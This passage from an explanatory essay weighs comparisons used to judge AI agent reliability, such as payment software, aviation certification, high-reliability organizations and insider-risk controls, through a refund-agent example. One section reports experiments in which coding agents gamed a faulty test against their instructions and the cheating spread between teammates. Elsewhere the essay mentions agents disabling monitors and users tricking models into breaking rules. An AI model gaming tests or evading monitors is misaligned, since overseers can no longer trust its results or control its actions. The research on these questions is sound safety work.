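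Developers test each part and then the whole against the specification. In a staged release, they give the new version to perhaps one checkout in a hundred and watch it before releasing it more widely, so that a mistake affects few customers and is easy to reverse. Customers will still do things that nobody tested. When this triggers a fault, the developers fix it and add a test that would catch it if it came back. They also change as little as possible from one version to the next, so most of the old version's track record still applies.

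These methods can work extremely well. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States had reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, or working 99.9994% of the time. Then, on January 15, 1990, a bug in a recent software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the requirement would have allowed in 180 years.

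### A model of repair

Engineers describe the effect of repairs with reliability growth models. A common one is

N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ sets the scale, and β shows whether the system is improving. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If β is less than 1, they become rarer as people find and fix the faults, and if it is more than 1, the system is getting worse. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, we get:

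| Hours of use | Expected failures so far | Current failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

So each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much use. On this curve, the early gains are quick, but reaching one failure per billion hours would take about 29 trillion years.

A β of 0.5 is realistic for at least one system. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system, in which developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. This estimate had grown less than fourfold, while the total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. A curve through these two points has a β of about 0.48.

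Later repairs prevent fewer failures because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

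Systems that learn from data can improve in this way too. Pan and colleagues also fitted a trend to disengagements per mile over the two years for each of the four self-driving car companies they compared. The rate fell for Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Waymo's fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. All four companies presumably updated their software many times in that period, so improvement can survive updates. But only two of the four clearly improved, which is a weaker record than we would expect from the claim that "engineers will fix it".

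### When a retrained model replaces the old one

A growth model assumes that a repair leaves most of the system as it was. Someone who corrects one line of payment software can usually say which behavior will change. But retraining an AI model can change its behavior on any request, including requests it used to handle correctly. So even when the retailer retrains the agent to fix a fault, it can't assume that the agent's earlier record still applies.

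Suppose the refund agent follows the curve in the table and has been running for 10,000 hours when the retailer installs a new model. If the change is an ordinary repair, we should expect about 0.5 failures in the next 100 hours. If the new model is in effect a new system that starts again at the beginning of the curve, we should expect 10. The actual number is probably in between, because the retailer keeps its old test cases and spending limits. The retailer could soon find out which figure is closer by releasing the new model in stages.

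Frequent replacement could cancel much of the benefit of repair. An agent that follows this curve for a full year has about 94 failures. If the retailer installs a new model every three months, and each one starts the curve again, the total is about 187. But new models are usually better than the ones they replace. If each began with half the λ of the one before, the total would be about 88, slightly fewer than the 94 from keeping and repairing the first model. Anyone arguing from past software therefore needs evidence of how much each new model improves on the last, which can't be found in the history of payment software.

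### The limit of testing

The alternative is to test each new version until we can be confident in it, which works for moderate levels of reliability. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

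If the refund agent handles 3,000 requests without an error, we can be reasonably sure that it errs less than once in a thousand requests. To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, we would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a single failure would be 114 years. Reliability growth models didn't rescue the situation. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from a small experimental program and calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs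 to reach the target. The last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear. (They also considered running several separately written versions of a program and taking a vote, which the next section takes up under redundancy.)

Littlewood and Strigini asked what we should believe about a system after it has run for a period without failures. If we start with no opinion about the failure rate, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting another million. Someone who has run only 1,000 hours of tests but is confident of a million hours without failure must have been almost as confident before the tests began.

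That prior confidence has to come from a reference class, such as earlier products that the same team built by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a class can add little. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all 10 of its past uses, and we had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that it will succeed next time is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software that could tell us, for example, whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire system, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the aircraft. Comparing either system with a language model must be much harder.

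AI has an advantage here because developers can run thousands of copies of a model on simulated tasks, so three million simulated refund requests might be affordable. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. But the main doubt about very long tests is whether they are realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If the simulated customers never lie as cleverly as real fraudsters, three million successes are weak evidence about fraud.

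### How aviation certifies software anyway

Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation regulators' target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excludes software faults. DO-178B, the standard for aviation software, set no numerical requirement for software errors because its writers had found no method they trusted for estimating the probability of such errors. It instead set requirements for how developers plan, document, review and test their software, which were stricter where a failure would be more dangerous. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording from a later standard, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

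Littlewood and Strigini thought this unsatisfactory. They said the regulators wanted a very low failure rate, couldn't show that the software met it, and accepted other, insufficient evidence instead. Others have cited the same limits on testing to defend the standard, arguing that nobody should demand an impossible proof. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that regulators still need some reason to think one set of practices works better than another. They found little hard evidence on that point, even though industry had used such practices for decades.

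Some products that contain complex software, such as airliners, have an excellent record over very many hours of use. But that record exists only because people used the products before anyone could show that they were reliable. Someone deciding whether to rely on a new AI system is in the position of a regulator before an airliner's first flight, and can't justify confidence in it by citing the record that airliners have now.

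Engineers can also design a system that doesn't need near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British guideline for nuclear plants, under which engineers must assume that safety software fails at least once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The plant therefore needs other protection. The retailer does something similar if it caps the agent's payments and keeps the rest of its money where the agent can't reach it.

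### Where AI differs

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He admires their methods but thinks we don't know how to apply them to AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever capable humans can.

One obstacle is writing the specification. Byrnes's colleagues knew what measurement a sensor had to output, how often, and how much noise was acceptable. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a comparable document when he started Amazon in 1994, because the cloud computing business he later built didn't exist even as an idea. An AI that could found and run such a company would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it what to do in each situation.

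Optimists can reply that most ordinary software lacks a complete specification too. Mike Dodds, of the verification company Galois, titled an essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. They can also say that we only need to specify what the AI must *not* do. LeCun proposes built-in guardrails that the system can't violate, and he told TIME that designing them would be somewhat like designing laws for people. Byrnes answers that a clever system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it follows only the letter of them. If it follows the spirit, the list can be as short as "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will follow the spirit.

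I put more weight on the optimists' reply for the refund agent, because the rule against refunds over $500 without a supervisor is short and ordinary software can enforce it. The reply is much weaker for an AI with a job as open-ended as running a company, where nobody would have listed most of the ways it could do harm.

A neural network also differs from an ordinary program because nobody can inspect it part by part. Training sets billions of numbers together, and no separate module contains the refund policy. The natural response is to treat the whole model as a single unreliable part and surround it with parts that engineers can inspect. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. A separate program that the agent can't alter should check each action before it takes effect.

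This is good engineering, and it makes the agent's failures more like those of ordinary software. But the separate program can stop only what it can detect. It will block a $5,000 refund but approve a $40 refund to someone who invented a story about a soaked parcel.

AI systems also face open-ended inputs. Payment software can reject anything that isn't a valid card number, but an AI refund agent has to accept whatever a customer writes, and some customers will try to trick it. Byrnes compares a tested AI to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may be useless at high speed in cold rain. He notes that, despite years of work, nobody has made a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

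An optimist can argue that operating systems also run programs their developers have never seen, and that they became dependable through use. If AI improves gradually, each release will meet only slightly different conditions from the last, and developers can fix what goes wrong. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works when the tests are harmless and resemble the real situation. But he argues that tests won't meet both conditions when AI systems first have a real chance to take power irreversibly, because no safe test can include that chance. Nobody could rehearse the sun probe's flight, and its sensors still worked on the first attempt, but the engineers understood them well enough to predict how they would behave. Byrnes says we are nowhere near that with AGI.

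So the dispute over open-ended inputs depends on whether we will be able to learn from the first serious failure. We almost certainly will with a system that handles refunds. But we can't use the history of software to predict whether we will with a system that could permanently disempower its developers, since no earlier software could have done so.

### Checked output and unchecked conduct

Formal verification is one kind of work for which we can rely on an AI's results without knowing how reliable the AI is. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing on any permitted input. This avoids the 3/n limit, because a proof covers every permitted input, not only those someone tried. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed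 yet. Experts later verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, but this took 20 person-years.

AI has made formal software verification much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

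We don't have to trust Claude to trust these results, because a proof checker, which is a small program, goes through each proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the model "hallucinates" nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model must try again. A model that gets nine proofs in ten wrong wastes computing time, but the proofs that pass are as good as an expert's.

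The assurance covers only what was proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 specific ways of running code from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A payment program could meet all these conditions and still send money to the wrong person. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and whether the model matches reality. They work for a company that sells such services, but Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point in 1993, before anyone sold AI-written proofs.

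A proof checker also examines only the finished proof. If an agent read confidential files or disabled a monitor while it was working, the proof would still pass. So 123 verified libraries are strong evidence that AI can produce dependable software, but almost no evidence about how an AI agent behaves when nobody checks its actions.

The retailer could still benefit from this work. It could have an AI write the program that enforces the agent's spending limits, along with a proof that no payment ever exceeds them. It could also use ordinary software to check that each order exists and that nobody has already refunded it. The manager's comparison with payment software would then be good for those properties, but it still wouldn't cover whether the agent acts on a false story or includes another customer's address in its reply.

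## Judging arguments from human institutions

The third manager argues from the refund desk, where limits, spot checks and a supervisor get good results from fallible clerks. He thinks the same arrangements would work for a fallible agent.

The hopeful argument from institutions is that organizations can make up for people's weaknesses by dividing work into roles and having some people check others, and that this should also work for AI. The argument doesn't require anyone to be especially wise or honest. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as saying, similarly, that researchers who study unusually safe organizations don't assume people behave with perfect rationality.

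Other people find the comparison with institutions worrying, because firms and bureaucracies drift from their purposes even when most of their staff mean well. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models to markets and bureaucracies rather than to clerks. A price, an official statistic and a model's answer all compress a lot of information into a useful but incomplete summary. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables to steer the economy and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building up. Farrell and colleagues add that editors, libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulators tempered earlier technologies of this kind, but only through long effort and with mixed success.

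Their comparison is more relevant to AI's effects on society than to its error rate. They deny that large models are agents, and *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay in the same line of work, calls it a category error to think models are becoming self-motivated agents. That description fits a chatbot that drafts cover letters better than it fits an agent that reads a complaint, checks an order and sends money.

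A third use of institutions is as a guide to managing AI. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), proposes that companies treat AI models like powerful insiders. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control; he doesn't say that models are malicious. Companies already know how to handle powerful insiders by establishing who each person is, limiting what that person can do, and keeping a log. Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that Nadella repeated the advice in Sydney in November. Neely adds that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because capability and authority are separate.

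The insider comparison is a reason to apply to AI the controls that companies use on staff. It doesn't depend on the model matching the staff's record, so those controls could be worth using even if AI turned out to be much less reliable than people. But we can't use the comparison to estimate how often AI will fail. Someone who says "we trust employees with this, so we can trust the agent" is making the hopeful argument again and needs evidence for it.

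### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how far good organization can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic side after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two features that Perrow thought made a system prone to accidents:

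- *Interactive complexity* means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand.
- *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, so there is little time to correct a mistake.

In a system with both features, small failures combine and spread before anyone knows what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the design of the system, not because it happens often. He also argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that nobody should build systems with both features if an accident would be extremely serious.

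Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only way he considered of making a system safer was adding backups. Engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, as lifeboats do whatever the reason a ship sinks. In a passage quoted in How We Learn Reading Room (2022), Perrow himself says that better organization and technology seem to have made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

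The optimistic side began with three researchers at Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) presents carriers as a challenge to the view that most such organizations will eventually fail spectacularly. Flight operations are so complex that nobody on the ship can know every task, so the crew divides them among small units. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These counts aren't adjusted for flight hours, but exposure alone could explain the drop only if the Navy flew about a hundred times as much in 1954 as in 2015.

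The researchers credited such organizations with four habits: they prioritize both safety and performance, build a culture of reliability, learn from accidents and near misses, and use a lot of redundancy. But the team chose organizations that did hazardous work and had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia. We can't tell from these cases whether the four habits prevent accidents, because organizations with many accidents may have the same habits. NASA's management also said that safety came first, and many of the space shuttle's critical parts had backups. Yet the shuttle program showed the kind of drift that the worried argument is about. Before the *Columbia* accident, shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline. Of more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, over 3,000 had waivers that allowed flights before engineers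 had fully resolved a possible problem.

Dulac and colleagues also raise a problem with the definition. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. If an organization could fail at any second, it has 86,400 chances a day, so it could have an accident every day and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues would compare accident rates for a given activity over the same period, and they say landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous by that measure.

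Their main objection is that the Berkeley cases don't have the features Perrow worried about. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay a landing or divert an aircraft. They also reported that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Nobody has that knowledge of a neural network, so AI differs from these cases in one of the conditions that made them reliable.

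The refund desk, like air traffic control, is loosely coupled. A payment can wait a day, the company can often recover a mistaken one, and one bad refund doesn't cause the next. The manager's hopeful argument is fairly good if the agent keeps to that arrangement. It is weaker if the company lets the agent pay instantly and connects it to other agents that reorder stock or flag fraud based on its decisions.

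### Nuclear weapons as a test

In *The limits of safety*, Sagan tested both theories on the organizations that controlled American nuclear weapons in the Cold War. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which made their record look excellent, but he found many close calls in formerly classified archives. Lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew into the Soviet warning network, and Air Force officers tampered with missiles to be able to launch them without orders.

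In a conference abstract also titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organizations can't be perfectly safe. Redundant safety devices often create hidden ways for everything to fail at once, tight coupling lets a failure spread quickly, and people's own interests limit what they learn from accidents. Sagan gives an example of the third reason in *On the Brink*, a book review in The American Scholar. After a Titan missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, the secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the Titan was perfectly safe to operate.

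It is hard to say which theory the evidence favors. A defender of the hopeful view can point out that every close call ended without a nuclear explosion, perhaps because some safeguard worked. Sagan thought the close calls counted against that view. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone should have expected.

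The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show that the risk is low. By the 3/n rule, about 45 years without one rules out only a risk above roughly 7% a year. Close calls are therefore much of the evidence we have about catastrophes, and an organization that hides them loses that evidence. The retailer would have this problem if it paid its refund managers a bonus for every month with no reported incidents involving the agent.

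### When several reviewers miss the same error

Both the hopeful argument and Sagan's objection to it center on redundancy. Suppose three people review every refund, each misses 10% of the errors, and an error gets through only if all three miss it. If they miss errors independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the errors get through.

Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that all three share, such as a confusing sentence in the refund policy. That cause affects 3% of all errors, and all three reviewers miss every one of these. They miss the remaining errors independently, which adds very little:

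0.03 + 0.97 × (0.07 / 0.97)³ ≈ 3.04%

| Reviewers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

The three reviewers let through about thirty times as many errors as the simple multiplication predicts. Hiring more reviewers can't bring the share of errors missed below 3%, but rewriting the confusing sentence could. Even if only 1% of each reviewer's misses had a shared cause, the three would together miss about 0.2% of errors, twice as many as independent reviewers would.

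Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

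The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, ten times as often, and in two cases eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Versions from both universities failed together, so the shared faults did not come from one university's teaching. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly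 similar.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the students had little professional experience, and all of them worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson conclude only that writing several versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for the most critical systems, because their failures are too rare to measure.

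Extra checks can also change how people behave. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists three ways that Sagan says adding guards could make a nuclear site less secure. The guards may share a fault, each may leave the work to the others, or the organization may take more risks because it feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of these, including the shared fault. At the retailer, a clerk who knows that two colleagues will read the same file may skim it, and the company may raise the refund limit because three people now check each request. But Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

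### Copies of one model

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions of a program again, now that language models can write them at little cost. The retailer could likewise inexpensively have a second agent review every refund. But if the reviewer is a copy of the first agent, it has the same training and probably the same blind spots, whereas Knight and Leveson's students at least had different backgrounds.

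*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often copies of the same model fail together. In an evaluation of 18,000 tasks, one agent handed work to another, and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents were copies of mistral-small-24b, a fairly small open model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Suppose each copy fails on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. With 90% overlap, both would fail on about 9.5%, so adding the second copy would prevent almost no failures.

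Some of that overlap may come from tasks that are hard for any model, or from bad work that the first agent passes on. But replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, which suggests that the shared model caused part of it. Choosing a replacement from another vendor gave no further improvement. Even among three agents built on different learning methods, McDonnell and colleagues (2026), whom Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, found that joint errors were about 3.5 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently.

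Shared faults can improve reliability when every step of a task has to succeed, because the failures bunch together in fewer attempts. In the chains of business tasks described earlier, models did much better than multiplication predicted, partly because a model's failures tend to fall on the same jobs. But when only one reviewer has to notice a mistake, shared faults make it more likely that they all miss it. Someone who treats failures as independent may therefore be too pessimistic about a long task and far too optimistic about the reviewers who check it.

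Pan and colleagues conclude that nobody should multiply the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that they fail independently. They also point out that an added agent may only reprocess what the others already know and lose details. The retailer can get this evidence by planting 1,000 wrong refunds among real ones. If the agent and the reviewer each miss 100, and their failures are independent, they should miss about 10 of the same ones. If they miss 60 of the same ones, the reviewer is catching only 40 of the agent's 100 misses, rather than the 90 expected from independent failures. The retailer might do better to have the reviewer work from different information, such as the warehouse's record of what came back.

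### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

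In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. What the record contained made a very large difference:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

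Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. The rejected cheat still showed them how to pass a test that every correct solution failed.

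Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. A warning was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated.

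The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

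Even so, these results count against the simplest form of the hopeful argument. The manager assumes that putting agents in an organization makes up for their individual faults, but in these experiments an agent that rarely cheated alone nearly always did so in a team that had accepted cheating. Human offices can go wrong in the same way, as Vaid notes, because people break rules more readily when they see that others do it and are approved of for it. One remedy the experiments suggest is to keep reviewers from seeing one another's verdicts until each has reached its own. The retailer can also learn little from testing a single agent about what that agent will do when it can read its teammates' files.

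### What else keeps clerks reliable

Checks are only part of why the refund desk works. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains the rest using the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. For example, an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten.

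Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals developers give an AI system are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Law and custom in effect fill the gaps in a person's contract, but not those in a robot's reward. Suppose a company rewards a robot only for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in the way. The robot knocks it over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed.

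Each of these influences on the clerk has at best a partial counterpart for the refund agent:

| What keeps a clerk reliable | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Legal liability | The company is liable, but the agent isn't |
| Reputation | The developer can lose customers, but the agent has no career to protect |
| Shared norms | The agent learns many norms in training but may not follow them |
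| Slow action | None by default, though the company can add delays and daily limits |
| Limited power | Permissions, if the agent can't change them |

Liability and reputation still matter, but they work through people. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. That gives airlines a reason to supervise their chatbots, but it doesn't give a chatbot a reason to be careful in the way that the threat of dismissal gives a clerk one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also thought outside penalties would be hard to apply to AI.

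They had more hope for norms, and proposed building AI that predicts how a community would judge an action and counts disapproval against it. Language models have since made the prediction much easier. The refund agent could probably tell that customers would object to its reading their other emails, even without a rule about it. But the AI also has to act on what it predicts. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, and most broke it once a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

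Human clerks' slowness protects the retailer, though no one planned it. A clerk who misunderstands the policy might handle 50 requests before the next day's spot check, while an agent could handle 10,000. The company can slow the agent down, but it then gives up some of the speed it is paying for, and competitors who don't slow their agents will look more efficient until something goes wrong.

Power is the influence whose loss would matter most with more advanced AI. A clerk who wants to steal a very large sum usually needs help, and any colleague she asks might report her. Copies of one agent may all take the same action without having to persuade one another. The record of human institutions also comes from members of roughly similar ability, so an auditor could usually follow what a clerk had done. Regulators do supervise banks that understand their own business better than any regulator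 does, but the 2008 financial crisis makes this example weak support for the hopeful argument.

### Checks that work better on machines

The manager can reasonably reply that AI also allows checks no employee would accept. The retailer can give the agent the same 10,000 requests before every update, including some from invented fraudsters, and compare the results. It can run one difficult request a thousand times to see how often the answer changes, whereas a clerk would remember the request and get tired. The company can also record everything the agent does, replay a mistake, and stop every copy at once.

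Nadella's list of controls relies heavily on these advantages. He wants a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, continuous tests that include failures and attacks, more than one model for important work, audits by someone other than the model, and an authorized person who can halt a model mid-task. Several of these go well beyond what most companies do with their staff. For routine work, I think these controls could more than make up for the model's lack of a career and a conscience, if the company actually uses them.

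Tests and logs have weaknesses too. Vaid's results show that an agent can pass when tested alone and fail in a team, so the tests have to include the other agents. A model's written explanation of its reasoning is also an imperfect record, and Nadella says that companies should require it but not depend on it. Records of payments and database queries are safer evidence. Somebody also has to read the logs. Knight Capital's staff received 97 warning emails, and nobody acted on them. If a company gives the job to another model, it may end up with what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", in which one opaque system monitors another and may share its faults.

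People can read a random sample instead, which is enough to measure routine errors. But a sample would almost certainly miss a single enormous payment to a fraudster, so the company still needs a spending limit that the agent can't lift.

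## Checking how a disputant chose the class

Each of the retailer's managers chose a comparison that supports what they already thought about the agent. This is easy to do because a refund agent belongs to many classes. Suppose ten classes fit it about equally well, and each is as likely to overstate the agent's error rate as to understate it. If the classes err independently, the chance that at least one understates the rate is 1,023 in 1,024, and so is the chance that at least one overstates it. A salesman and a worried supervisor could each search the ten and almost certainly find a class that supports their own side. Because all ten fit about equally well, we can't detect this by testing fit alone, and we also have to ask how each person found their class.

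### Listing only the false alarms

Yudkowsky's objection to collecting cases that ended the same way applies to two well-known arguments for optimism about AI. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traced the fear that our inventions will destroy us to the myth of Prometheus, and pointed out that fire became a foundation of civilization. In a public debate the same year, LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing because it would ruin people's memories, and that people once thought train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. Both arguments imply that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

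Critics reply that this is survivorship bias, mistaking the cases that passed some filter for all the cases. A technology gets onto the list only if the warnings about it proved wrong. The list therefore leaves out airships, which some people rightly thought too dangerous for mass transport, and the pesticides and food additives that turned out to be harmful. It could look the same whether 5% or 95% of warnings about technology came true, so we can't use it to tell which figure is closer.

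An optimist could answer that regulators catch most dangerous technologies and will do the same with AI. That is a better argument, but it depends on whether existing rules cover what AI systems do, which the history of trains doesn't show. Pessimists make the same mistake in the other direction when they cite a list of AI failures such as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's, because the list includes only systems that failed.

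### One case presented as a pattern

Some arguments cite a single false alarm. One that circulated on social media was that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. (Coffee isn't even a clear false alarm. Kings worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organize revolutions in England and France.)

How much a false alarm should change our minds depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose we can't decide whether 20% or 80% of warnings come true. If someone picks a warning at random and it proves false, that is four times as likely if the true figure is 20%, so we should shift noticeably toward 20%. If someone goes looking for a false alarm, they will find one whichever figure is true, so their example shouldn't change our minds at all.

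People who worry about AI use single cases too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the risks, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks something must be impossible because a famous scientist says so. But scientists were right to call perpetual motion impossible, so the story is almost no evidence that superintelligence is possible.

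### Technology as a whole

A disputant can avoid picking cases by counting all of them, as people do when they say that technology has made life better and AI is a technology. This class contains plows, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, so it fails the test on subgroups. People who say that technology is good also tend to leave nerve gas and nuclear bombs out of the class, because they think of them as weapons. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon, or as an alien mind, will get a much gloomier forecast.

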